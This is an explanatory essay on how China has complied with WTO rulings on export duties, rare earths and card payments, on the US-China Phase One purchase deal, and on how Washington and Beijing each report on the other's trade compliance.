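According to Jiang's doctoral thesis in law, *'Greening' the WTO Ban on China's Export Duties* (2020), China taxed exports of 58 products when it joined the WTO. In 2006 it began to tax a wider range of goods whose production uses a lot of energy, pollutes or depletes resources, including some that were not among the 84 permitted. A foreign government could establish the breach by comparing the list of taxed goods with the list of those China was allowed to tax. When the first case reached a panel, China did not contest the breach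 and argued only that it was justified.

That case, DS394, began on 23 June 2009. USTR's *Measures Relating to the Exportation of Various Raw Materials* lists nine materials that steel, aluminium and chemical makers need, from bauxite to zinc. China taxed exports of some of them at 10 to 40 percent and limited others by quota. The European Union and Mexico joined the American complaint.

The second case, DS431, concerned tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, batteries and lighting. China had cut its rare earth quotas in 2010, and world prices had jumped. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained on 13 March 2012, three weeks after WTO members adopted the first ruling. China had not yet lifted the duties condemned in that ruling.

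| Step | Nine raw materials (DS394) | Rare earths, tungsten, molybdenum (DS431) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 23 June 2009 | 13 March 2012 |
| Panel set up | 21 December 2009 | 23 July 2012 |
| Panel ruling | 5 July 2011 | 26 March 2014 |
| Appeal ruling | 30 January 2012 | 7 August 2014 |
| Members adopt the rulings | 22 February 2012 | 29 August 2014 |
| Duties end | 1 January 2013 | 1 May 2015 |

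China ended its rare earth quotas on 1 January 2015, according to Law360's *Is China Compliant With Its Export Restraint Obligations?* (2015). That was four months before the deadline of 2 May 2015 that the parties had agreed on, according to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*.

In its *Statement by U.S. Trade Representative Michael Froman on Chinese Policies* (2015), USTR said that American manufacturers had been paying up to 300 percent more for these materials than their Chinese competitors. The duties were only 15 to 25 percent, so if that figure is right, the quotas must have caused most of the gap. In *China ends export duties on rare-earth metals* (2015), BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, expected little change in world prices because China was replacing the lost revenue with a resource tax of 7 to 27 percent.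 Foreign buyers might therefore pay about as much as before. But the tax also raises costs for Chinese buyers, and the complaint had been about the difference between Chinese and foreign prices.

### Why the conservation defence failed

Article XX of GATT lets members depart from its rules for certain purposes, including protecting health and conserving natural resources that can run out. China relied on it in both cases, and the judges ruled differently on duties than on quotas.

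The ban on export duties is in the Accession Protocol, so the judges first had to decide whether an exception in GATT Article XX could excuse a breach of it. The treaties do not contain an explicit answer. Section 5.1 of the Protocol, on the right to import and export, contains a phrase preserving China's right to regulate trade, and in the dispute over books and films the Appellate Body had ruled that this phrase allowed China to invoke Article XX. Section 11.3, which contains the ban on duties, has no such phrase, and the Appellate Body concluded that members had left the exception out on purpose. China argued that a state does not give up its right to protect the environment by staying silent. The first panel answered that China had exercised its right to regulate trade when it negotiated the Protocol.

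One member of the second panel sided with China, reasoning that the ban on duties simply extended China's GATT obligations on the same subject, and that members would have said so if they had meant to take the exception away. Argentina, Brazil and Russia agreed. The majority conceded that a reading which stopped China from protecting its environment might be "manifestly absurd or unreasonable", but said that China had other ways to protect it and had never shown that export duties were the only one.

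The result is harsh, because most other members may tax mineral exports for any reason, while China may not do it even to reduce pollution. But the judges were right that an export duty is a poor way to reduce pollution, since a mine pollutes as much whether its metal is exported or sold at home. They used similar reasoning on the quotas, to which Article XX did apply. USTR's *U.S. First Integrated Executive Summary* (2013) quotes the first ruling's remark that for conserving a resource "what matters is its pace of extraction". A quota that limits only foreign buyers lets Chinese factories use as much as they like.

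China followed both rulings closely but kept similar restrictions on other materials. On 13 July 2016 the United States filed a third complaint, over duties of 5 to 20 percent on ten other materials, including antimony, cobalt, copper and graphite. The European Union filed its own case within a week and added indium. According to Third World Network, American delegates said these restrictions resembled the ones the WTO had already condemned twice. China invoked Article XX again. Members agreed to set up a panel but never chose its judges, and China's tariff plan for 2018 dropped the duties.

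### The same minerals under licence

China abolished the rare earth quotas in 2015 but still required exporters to get a licence. American officials welcomed the change but worried that the licences could become quotas in practice, according to IndustryWeek's *China scraps rare earths export quota after WTO ruling* (2015). Ten years later, licensing did restrict exports, though China now cited national security instead of conservation.

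In April 2025 China began to require case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in the strongest magnets. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) says China was responding to American tariffs but cited security as its reason. In October 2025 China added controls on five more elements and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It paused the October controls for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The April licensing rules have stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

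All three governments that won the rare earths case have since faced controls aimed at them in particular:

- In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, noted that China did not specify which items it meant.
- In June it barred Chinese suppliers from selling such goods to ten American companies, including the rare earth producer MP Materials, after Washington had added Chinese firms to a military list.
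- In July it did the same to 14 European entities, after the EU had put 14 firms from mainland China and Hong Kong under sanctions.

China also has a ban on selling antimony to American buyers and a stricter review for graphite, two of the materials in the 2016 case. It has suspended both measures until 27 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

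The rulings of 2012 and 2014 do not settle whether any of this is lawful. GATT's separate security exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as trade in military supplies or an international emergency. China did not rely on that exception in the minerals cases. Its foreign ministry says the controls on Japan are meant to prevent "remilitarization" and the acquisition of nuclear weapons, as Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) reported. The claim has some basis, because missiles contain these magnets. China can also point out that the United States has long controlled foreign-made goods that depend on American semiconductor technology.

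The timing suggests that the licences also serve as a bargaining tool. China has suspended controls for two months at a time during trade talks. In October 2026 its commerce ministry offered to keep making rare earth licences easier for European buyers and said it hoped Europe would do the same for Chinese firms, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). But controls can both protect security and help in a negotiation, and a WTO panel might find it hard to separate the two purposes.

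For anyone monitoring China, licences are much harder to judge than duties. A 25 percent duty is published in a schedule, but a licence can be late for many reasons, and outsiders can't see the ministry's file. Foreign governments can still see the effect in their own customs data. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026) reports that Japan's dysprosium imports fell by 82 percent to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, and that none came from China in four of the six months. Those figures do not show how many applications China refused, or whether the buyers made civilian or military goods.

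Promises about licensing have also become vaguer. In October 2025 Washington said that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After the two presidents met in May 2026, the White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* takes the change of wording to mean that Washington has tacitly accepted the licensing system.

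### Ten years to a card licence

When a customer of one Chinese bank pays in a shop that uses another, a card network carries the payment between the two banks and charges a fee. For payments in yuan, that network was the state-owned China UnionPay. USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Electronic Payment Services* lists the rules that kept UnionPay in that role. Every yuan card payment in China had to go through UnionPay, every card for such payments had to carry its logo, and every shop terminal and cash machine had to accept its cards.

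The United States filed its complaint, DS413, on 15 September 2010 under the WTO's agreement on services. In July 2012 the panel found that China had broken its commitments but rejected the claim that UnionPay was an "across-the-board monopoly supplier". China's commerce ministry stressed that rejection and called the market "already very open", according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. China did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the ruling on 31 August 2012.

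China had eleven months to comply, until July 2013. According to Global Trade Relations (2022), it repealed or invalidated the measures that the panel had faulted, said in October 2014 that it would open the market to foreign networks, formally decided to do so in April 2015, and issued further instructions through its central bank in 2016 and 2017. CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* reports that the central bank did not approve Mastercard, American Express and others to set up card operations until early 2020. They still needed a licence to clear payments, which American Express received in June 2020 and Mastercard's joint venture received in November 2023.

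Complying with the bank card ruling took more than complying with the minerals rulings. China could end an export duty by no longer collecting it. Scrapping the rule that sent every payment through UnionPay did not make a second network available, because a foreign company still needed a licence and China took years to set out how to get one. The ruling did not require China to license any particular company by a set date, so Washington could never easily show that another month of waiting was a breach. A banking regulator has reasons to examine a new payment network carefully, but these hardly explain a ten-year wait.

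### A good record with three weaknesses

The legal scholar Weihuan Zhou counts 47 complaints against China up to 1 October 2021. They covered 34 separate matters, because several governments often sue over the same measure. China had settled 15 of these matters and carried out adverse rulings in 12. Six were still in litigation, and one had lapsed. Outside disputes over China's own anti-dumping and countervailing duties, Zhou finds only one major failure to comply, over who may import films, and China partly made up for that by letting in more American films. He considers this record better than those of the other large traders.

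The count treats the payments case as a success because China revised its regulations. That is a fair test of whether a government has obeyed a ruling, but an American card company that had to wait until 2020 would probably have used a different test. Zhou himself notes that China's opaque system makes it hard to tell how officials apply the new rules in practice. He gives the example of import rights for books and other cultural goods, which China formally opened.

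Governments also choose which cases to bring. The Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, counted ten American complaints against China that had reached a WTO panel by 2018, and the United States won all ten. A perfect record is likely when a government sues only over measures it can document. As of 2021, nobody had used the WTO's tribunals to enforce China's promise that its state firms would act on commercial considerations, or its promise to let markets set prices. We can learn from these cases how China responds when it loses over a published rule, but very little about the promises that nobody has taken to court.

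China's own interests also explain part of the record. Zhou notes that ending the tax refunds for chipmakers and the subsidies for wind turbine makers suited China's plans, and that the industries lost little. Removing the mineral duties fitted a reform that was already under way. He thinks Beijing has used rulings as outside pressure for changes that part of the government already wanted, while limiting the rulings' effect on the policies it cared about most.

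He identifies three weaknesses in the system, all of which other members, including the United States and the European Union, have exploited.

China could breach a commitment for years before complying with a ruling. Every litigated case that wasn't about anti-dumping or countervailing duties took at least three years from complaint to compliance. China's extra charges on foreign car parts lasted about three and a half years after the first complaint, by which time its car industry had become the second largest in the world. When China lost cases about its own anti-dumping duties, it usually reopened the investigation and kept the duty in the meantime. It kept one on American electrical steel from April 2010 to April 2015.

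The second problem is repeated breach. A ruling binds the parties only on the measure in dispute, so the two minerals rulings did not oblige China to drop its duties on antimony or cobalt, even though the same sentence of the Protocol forbade them. China sets such duties and quotas each year, so it can easily remove them and later bring them back, and a complainant has to start a new case each time.

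The third weakness is that a country can comply with a ruling and then pursue the same aim through a new policy. After losing the car parts case, China gave large subsidies to makers of electric and other new-energy vehicles. Challenging a new policy takes a new complaint, and sometimes a new legal theory. The export licences of 2025 fit this pattern, though Zhou was writing before China introduced them.

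### What the winner does not get back

Temporary breaches are profitable because WTO remedies apply only to the future. A losing country must bring its measure into line within a reasonable period. If it does, the case ends and the winner gets no compensation for the years before.

Suppose a European magnet maker bought $10 million of Chinese rare earths a year and its supplier passed on the full cost of a 20 percent export duty. The duty cost the magnet maker $2 million a year, or a little over $6 million between the complaint in March 2012 and the end of the duties in May 2015, and it got none of this back. Had China kept the duties beyond the deadline, the European Union could have asked for permission to raise its own tariffs on Chinese goods in proportion to the trade lost from then on, but the magnet maker would have received none of the revenue.

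A government that expects to lose can therefore plan to profit from a breach for about three years and then comply on the last day allowed. It pays legal fees, suffers some embarrassment, and may lose some goodwill in other negotiations. The rule does have advantages, because a government that had to pay for every past year of a breach might prefer to ignore the ruling, and many governments would probably have refused to join a system that could make them pay.

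### An appeal that nobody can hear

Even this limited remedy depends on the ruling becoming final. Members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, and the United States repeatedly blocked appointments. In December 2019 two judges' terms ended, leaving only one of the three needed to hear an appeal. In a reform proposal in May 2019, China had blamed the blockage on a "certain member".

One reason for it was Washington's complaint that the judges wrote new law, as in DS379. The other was its complaint that they ignored their deadline. Under WTO rules, an appeal may "in no case" last more than 90 days, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2019). Going by the dates of the American filings, the rare earths appeal took about 120 days and the raw materials appeal at least 145, so the second complaint is accurate. The United States won both appeals. In both, it also welcomed the judges' answer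 on whether Article XX could excuse an export duty, a question the treaties did not address, so its objection to judges filling gaps was inconsistent.

The loss of the Appellate Body affects every panel ruling, because a ruling binds nobody until WTO members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic unless a party appeals, which suspends it until the Appellate Body has finished. Since the Appellate Body can no longer hear cases, an appeal now suspends adoption indefinitely, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The ruling stays public, but the loser never gets a deadline to comply and the winner never gains the right to retaliate. If the Appellate Body had stopped working before March 2014, China could have appealed the rare earths panel's ruling and kept its duties, without ever facing the 2 May 2015 deadline.

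The United States appealed the ruling against its Section 301 tariffs into the void, and the European Union has also appealed rulings this way. China followed in 2021, after a panel upheld American restrictions on imported solar cells. China was the complainant, so its appeal could not remove the restrictions and only kept the American victory from becoming final.

China, the European Union and other members have agreed on a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. Arbitrators under this arrangement issued the 2025 decision on Chinese court orders in patent cases. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement doesn't cover disputes between Washington and Beijing. Zhou warned that China would have less and less reason to comply with rulings if other large members kept appealing into the void. If Washington won a panel ruling against the rare earth licences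 today, Beijing could appeal into the void, as Washington did over its tariffs.

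## The 2020 purchase deal with numbers and no judge

On 15 January 2020, about a month after the Appellate Body lost the judges it needed to hear appeals, the United States and China signed the Phase One trade agreement. It set dollar targets for Chinese purchases of American goods and services, and included promises on intellectual property, technology transfer, farm trade and finance. The agreement provided for no judges, so each government would decide for itself whether the other had broken its promises.

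The agreement paused a tariff war that had begun in July 2018 with the first Section 301 duties. The United States dropped one planned round of duties and halved another from 15 to 7.5 percent, but kept 25 percent duties on Chinese goods worth about $250 billion a year. China also kept its retaliatory tariffs, though its importers could apply for exemptions.

### Counting the purchases

China promised to buy at least $200 billion more over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate of about $151 billion a year. The minimum was $227.9 billion in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021, or $502.4 billion in all. The 2021 minimum was about 80 percent more than China bought in 2017.

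Outsiders could independently verify the part of this promise that covered goods. In *US-China phase one tracker* (2021), Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, compared China's monthly purchases with the targets, using both Chinese import data and American export data. Both countries record the same soybean shipments, so neither government could inflate the total without contradicting the other's data. Nobody has a comparable check on whether China's state firms base their purchases on commercial considerations.

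Bown (2022) calculated in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* that China bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of what it had promised. That was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought in two years at the 2017 rate.

| Category | Share of covered exports in 2017 | Share of 2020–21 target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 44% | 59% |
| Services | 37% | 52% |
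| Farm goods | 14% | 83% |
| Energy | 5% | 37% |

Even so, the two governments describe the result differently. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the promise at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion. That promise is over $30 billion larger than in Bown's count, but the share China met is nearly the same. The white paper *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025) notes that Chinese imports of American goods grew by 10.1 percent in 2020 and 31.9 percent in 2021. These figures are compatible with Bown's because they leave out services and measure growth from 2019, when the tariff war had already cut trade.

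### Why China fell short

The pandemic explains much of the shortfall in services. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and tourism and business travel fell by 90 percent in 2020. The pandemic explains less of the shortfall in goods. China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose by 31 percent in 2021, so Chinese buyers were spending, but not enough on American products.

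Some causes of the shortfall predated the agreement. After the 2018 tariffs, carmakers such as Tesla and BMW moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States, and they did not move it back. American car exports reached 39 percent of their target. Aircraft exports reached 18 percent, after two crashes led regulators to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. The American energy industry told the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to meet the energy targets. Bown sees "some degree of bad faith on both sides" in signing a deal with such targets.

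The targets were also hard to reconcile with what the United States had demanded in 2001, when China promised not to influence its state firms' commercial decisions. A government can't guarantee a purchase total without influencing what somebody buys. Bown thinks the agreement may have pushed demand from private Chinese companies towards state-owned ones, because it left China's retaliatory tariffs in place. The State Council Information Office maintains that Chinese companies followed commercial principles and had good reasons to buy elsewhere. American beef, for example, cost about 50 percent more than South American beef. That is a fair defence of the companies, but Beijing should not have promised a total if they were free to refuse expensive beef.

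Customs data could therefore show that China missed the target but not whether it had tried to meet it. A promise about something a government does itself, such as removing a tariff, avoids this problem because no outside event can excuse breaking the promise.

### How the dispute chapter worked

Each government set up an office to handle complaints. USTR said that the American one would monitor China's implementation, and gave companies a telephone number to call. A trade law blog post, *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), reproduces the procedure in Article 7.4:

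1. The complaining government sends a written complaint to the other government's office, which assesses it. The complaint need not identify any company.
2. If the two offices cannot settle the matter, it goes to a deputy US trade representative and a Chinese vice minister, and then to the trade representative and a vice premier.
3. If they fail too, the two sides consult quickly on how to respond to the complainant's losses.
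4. If they still disagree, the complainant may suspend one of its own obligations or take another measure that it considers proportionate.
5. A government that thinks the complainant acted in good faith may not retaliate. If it thinks the complainant acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement.

If Washington had decided under the Phase One deal that China owed it $20 billion in missed purchases, and had put new duties on $40 billion of Chinese toys, China could not have asked an arbitrator whether the duties were proportionate. It would have had to accept the American figure or end the agreement. In the WTO dispute over countervailing duties, an arbitrator set a limit on retaliation that fell between the two sides' figures.

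The blog post questions what the chapter added, since the Trump administration was already imposing tariffs whenever China's trade practices displeased it. Letting a government complain without naming a company was an improvement, because many firms feared reprisals. But complaints were confidential, so outsiders could not expect to learn whether anyone had made one or how it ended.

According to the State Council Information Office, neither side started the procedure in 2020 or 2021, and the United States had still not done so by April 2025. In 2020 and 2021, officials held six high-level calls, five quarterly meetings of vice ministers and 14 meetings of more junior officials. Yet by June 2020 China had bought only 54 percent of what it needed to be on schedule, and Washington had the data and the right to act alone.

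The United States probably held back because acting would have gained it little. Most of the tariffs it might have imposed were already in force, and a new round could have led China to withdraw from the agreement, ending its promises on farm trade and intellectual property. The pandemic had also given China a credible excuse, and China could have invoked the agreement's clause on unforeseeable events.

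### China's case against the United States

Beijing says it honoured the agreement and Washington did not. It says its duty to buy expired at the end of 2021, and that American sanctions and export controls had made the targets harder to reach. It also complains that since 2020 the United States has repeatedly added Chinese companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence.

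This argument has some merit, because the United States was pressing China to buy more while restricting the sale of advanced technology that Chinese companies wanted. But the State Council Information Office's main example is the chip controls of October 2022, which came ten months after the purchase period ended. According to Bown, American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment accelerated during the purchase period, partly because Chinese firms stockpiled them in fear of being cut off. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 also hurt American exporters, but China signed the agreement knowing that most of those tariffs would stay.

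China has more specific complaints about the other chapters:

- **Poultry.** The United States promised to start evaluating a Chinese region's claim to be free of bird flu within 30 days of a complete request. China applied for part of Shandong province in November 2020. It says the Americans refused recognition because the birds there were vaccinated, even though China had recognised American regions as disease-free. As China quotes it, the clause required an evaluation and did not guarantee approval.
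- **Technology transfer.** Both governments promised not to pressure the other's companies into transferring technology as part of an acquisition or joint venture. China says the American law requiring the sale of the video app TikTok broke that promise. Washington says the law protects national security.
- **Currency.** After the signing, the US Commerce Department began to treat an undervalued yuan as a possible subsidy in duty cases. China says the two sides had agreed to settle exchange rate disputes through the agreement's own procedure and, if that failed, with help from the International Monetary Fund.

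China also cites the duties that the United States imposed in 2025, first 20 percent, then another 34 and another 50. Those duties cannot explain purchases that China failed to make four years earlier, but they weaken an American demand that China keep the rest of the deal.

In its white paper, China accuses Washington of acting against "the spirit of the Agreement", much the same charge American officials had long made about China and the WTO. Some of China's points, such as the one about TikTok, also rest on the agreement's text. No tribunal exists to rule on any of them, so each government has kept publishing its own account.

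### Promises granted more than once

Under the intellectual property chapter, China mostly had to change its laws, and it did so. In September 2020 its highest court issued new rules on the theft of trade secrets, in October the legislature amended the patent law, and in July 2021 regulators set up a system for settling drug patent disputes early. Anyone who reads Chinese can confirm these changes.

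In China IPR's *Regifting, Signaling, and Implementation* (2026), Mark Cohen, who took part in the 2016 talks, compares China's promises from 2016 and 2020 with what USTR was still complaining about in March 2026. Trade secrets, drug patents, the openness of enforcement and trademarks registered in bad faith recur. A bad-faith registrant might register a foreign brand in China to sell it back to its owner.

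Cohen calls one of China's negotiating habits "regifting", or formally promising what it already does. In Phase One, China promised that courts could issue pretrial orders to stop suspected trade secret theft. Chinese courts already had this power and had used it for the American drug company Eli Lilly years earlier. "Signaling" is taking a visible but partial step shortly before talks, such as publishing some trade secret judgments in 2026. In "wait-it-out", China delays, or makes the change through a low-level rule or short campaign that it can easily reverse.

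Phase One also repeated older commitments outside intellectual property. China lists the licences of American Express and Mastercard among its achievements under the deal, although it had lost the WTO case on card payments in 2012. Its purchases of American maize and wheat exceeded expectations partly because, as Bown notes, it had begun to comply with a 2019 WTO ruling on the farm quotas that Australia had asked about in 2002. So some of the benefits the United States received under the deal were things China already owed to every WTO member.

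A repeated promise may still be worth having if the new version is clearer. Phase One's technology transfer clauses, for example, are more detailed than Section 7.3 of the 2001 Protocol. But negotiators on both sides have a reason to accept a repeated promise that adds nothing, because one government gives up little and the other can announce a success.

Cohen criticizes the agreements for often requiring only that China "shall enact a measure", without specifying whether it must be a statute, a cabinet regulation, a court interpretation or a ministry's rule. A ministry can withdraw its own rule far more easily than the legislature can repeal a statute. He also wants negotiators to ask whether foreigners use a reform once it exists.

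If a former employee takes a foreign company's formula to a Chinese competitor, the law now lets the company ask a court to stop the competitor at once. To judge whether the law works, an outsider needs to know how many foreign companies asked, how many succeeded and how long they waited, but courts may not publish enough decisions to show this. If few companies asked, they may have distrusted the courts, found the procedure too expensive, or not known about it. Cohen suggests comparing how often companies use different remedies, which would at least narrow down the reasons.

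The Chinese government publishes enforcement figures. Its market regulators investigated nearly 675,000 cases in a 2024 campaign on intellectual property, including 43,900 for trademark infringement and counterfeit patents. These totals do not separate foreign complainants from Chinese ones, so they are not enough to answer Cohen's question.

### The 2025 investigation and the new purchase promises

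On 24 October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase deadline, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into whether China had carried out Phase One. It alleged failures on purchases, intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and finance. It set a hearing for 16 December and asked the public what duties would be appropriate. *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, pointed out that the official notice never mentioned the agreement's own dispute chapter. Washington had therefore chosen a domestic procedure over the agreement's, which also let it act alone but required it to take its complaint through several levels of Chinese officials.

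Before the end of that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced a one-year suspension of measures from a separate Section 301 investigation, into Chinese shipbuilding. It is unclear whether the truce also stopped the Phase One investigation. If that investigation is still open, USTR can find a breach and impose duties, and Washington can use that threat in the talks.

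The truce revived purchase targets. According to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (2025), China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, China also committed to buy at least $17 billion a year of other farm goods over the same three years, prorated for 2026, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Agri-Pulse's *China commits to at least $17 billion in ag buys a year*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called this an "aggregate" figure, according to the University of Illinois's Farm Policy News.

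Washington seems to have learned something from Phase One, whose dollar targets became harder or easier to meet as prices changed. When oil prices collapsed in April 2020, the same number of barrels counted for less. A target in tonnes avoids this problem, but the $17 billion target does not. Because that target is a single total for all farm goods, China can also choose which crops to buy, and a maize grower has no specific figure to hold China to.

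At the September 2026 summit in Washington, which also produced the AI incident channel, the White House said that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal "in 2027 and 2028". As reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the promise could mean 10 million tonnes a year or half that, 10 million over both years. The Chinese government's one-page statement gave few details.

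The summit also left both sides with commitments to carry out. A new Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed on in May, had settled on $30 billion of goods from each country that could receive lower tariffs, according to Law360's *US, China Reach Deal On Tariff Cuts On $30B In Goods Each*. The list covers non-sensitive goods such as farm products and holiday decorations. The United States kept its most advanced chips out of the talks, as The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) reported, so China's old complaint about export controls remains. The two presidents extended the truce only to 10 January 2027, well before most of the purchases fall due.

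The United States has kept up pressure on China while bargaining with it. It opened new trade investigations while the two countries were preparing the September summit, and Seth (2026) reported in *US tariff probe unlikely to derail fall Xi-Trump meeting* that analysts expected the talks to go ahead anyway. On 6 November 2026, Greer and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Vice Premier He Lifeng to carry out the Busan arrangement fully and immediately, according to a Treasury statement carried by Newsroom America (2026).

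## How Washington and Beijing report on each other

American complaints about the purchase deal also go into a yearly report to Congress. The 2000 law that made China's ordinary tariff treatment permanent requires USTR to report on whether China keeps its accession commitments and any promises it has made to the United States alone. Since 2023 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has published its own yearly report on whether the United States obeys WTO rules. In both cases the government that collects and judges the evidence is also a party to the disputes.

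### How USTR gathers its evidence

USTR's *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning China's Compliance* (2026) invited written comments of up to 30 pages, due by 17 September, on subjects from import licences and subsidies to the courts. It also scheduled a public hearing for 30 September, with at most five minutes for each witness.

A company can send USTR confidential business information if it also files a public version, but its name goes on both. Chinese regulators can therefore learn that the company complained, even if it keeps the details confidential. This gives companies another reason to let a trade association complain for them.

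The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), an American lobby for patent owners, filed its comments on the last day. It objected in its *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026) that Chinese courts set worldwide licence fees for patents that manufacturers must use to meet a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. A court in Chongqing did this in late 2023 in a dispute between the Chinese phone maker OPPO and Nokia, over Nokia's objection. C4IP wants China to prove its compliance "through verifiable changes in how its courts and agencies treat U.S. innovators". Two former heads of the US patent office chair the group, so it knows the subject, but it also exists to strengthen patent rights. Its example is easy to check because it names the court and the parties, but the example involves a Finnish company rather than an American one.

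USTR specifically asked for "unresolved compliance issues", which makes sense for an agency deciding what to pursue next but gives companies whose problems China has fixed little reason to write. In 2025 USTR received only 12 submissions, according to its *Postponement of Public Hearing Concerning China's Compliance with WTO Commitments* (2025). It then postponed the hearing because Congress had not passed a budget. The report that followed covers subjects from potatoes to cloud computing, so much of its evidence must have come from other sources, including USTR's own staff.

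Two days after the 2026 hearing, The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) reported that a senior American trade official had accused Beijing of targeting entire industrial sectors for global dominance. USTR had not yet written that year's report, so the new comments probably did little to shape the official's view.

### How the American verdict hardened

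One early American complaint, in December 2002, was that China was late in translating its trade laws, which anyone could confirm. By its report for 2017, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) regretted the terms on which the United States had supported China's entry into the WTO.

USTR's report for 2021 was the first under Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, as Taipei Times (2022) noted. USTR concluded that the Phase One deal had not addressed its main concerns about Chinese industrial policy. According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, USTR called China's compliance record "poor" and wrote that years of talks and WTO lawsuits "did not result in meaningful changes". It blamed the "unenforceable" promises that China had made in talks and the WTO's inability to discipline China, and it wanted "solutions independent of the WTO". The law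 firm found it curious that the new strategy began with holding China to its existing commitments and engaging it in talks, two approaches that USTR had just described as failures.

In a later report, probably the one for 2023, USTR called China's economic system "predatory" and wrote that this system causes the vast majority of the harm China does to other members, rather than "periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules", as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. If so, a report on compliance can't measure most of the harm. Beijing could cite USTR's statement in its own defence, although USTR also accused it of violating and evading the rules.

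The layout of USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance*, published in March 2026, reflects the change. USTR assesses China's "Adoption of Market-Oriented Principles" separately from its "Compliance with WTO Rules". The report has about one page on enforcement through the WTO and about three on enforcement by other means. Some 50 pages of specific concerns follow, which still include a separate entry on translations.

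Administrations of both parties wrote these reports, so one president's politics can't explain the harder tone. China's policies had also changed. But USTR had a reason to find progress in the early years, when it was defending the deal that let China into the WTO, and since 2018 it has had tariffs to justify.

### Russia after the witnesses left

Congress ordered a similar report on Russia in 2012, the year Russia joined the WTO. In its *Report on the Implementation and Enforcement of Russia's WTO Commitments*, USTR says it did not engage with Russia at all in 2025 because of the war in Ukraine.

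USTR reports that Russia promised tariff ceilings on 11,170 kinds of goods and had put them all in place by January 2020. American officials know of no problem with Russia's customs fees. Yet USTR concludes that Russia "continues its disregard for its WTO commitments", citing import bans and rules that push government bodies, state companies and even private firms to buy Russian goods. Both findings can be true because a government can keep tariffs low while blocking imports by other means.

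USTR has lost most of its evidence because of the war. Trade in goods between the United States and Russia fell from $36 billion in 2021 to $3.5 billion in 2024, and hundreds of American companies left Russia or cut back. In 2025 nobody asked to testify on Russia's compliance, so USTR dropped the hearing. In 2018 the United States sued Russia over duties of 25 to 40 percent on American industrial goods, which Russia had imposed in retaliation for American steel and aluminium tariffs. The case has been stalled since 2022 because Washington stopped engaging with Moscow.

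Washington has also lost leverage over Russia, because it withdrew the country's ordinary tariff treatment in 2022 and has few trade penalties left to threaten. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Russia Moving Away from WTO Principles but U.S. Has Little Recourse* reports that USTR had already acknowledged this in its report for that year. Cutting trade with a country at war may have been justified, but it removed the companies that could have described Russia's conduct.

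### Beijing's report on Washington

MOFCOM released its *2025年美国履行世贸组织规则义务情况报告* ("2025 Report on WTO Compliance of the United States") on 17 October 2025, a week before USTR opened its investigation into the Phase One deal. A ministry official said the WTO needs "mutual oversight" among its members (MOFCOM, 2025). The official described the report as an objective assessment and mentioned no public hearing or call for comments.

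The ministry describes the United States as a wrecker of the multilateral trading system, a bully, a practitioner of double standards on industrial policy and a disrupter of global supply chains. It also credits Washington with helping to create the WTO and taking leading roles in several trade agreements. It then lists concerns in eleven areas, including the rejection of Chinese prices in anti-dumping cases and the treatment of Chinese companies as public bodies.

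The strongest charges concern public acts. In April 2025 the United States announced an extra tariff of at least 10 percent on its trading partners' goods, with higher rates for some, such as 46 percent for Vietnam and 50 percent for Lesotho. The differing rates conflict with the WTO's rule of equal treatment. American tariff ceilings average 3.4 percent, according to USTR's report on Russia, so an extra 10 points would raise most duties far above their ceilings.

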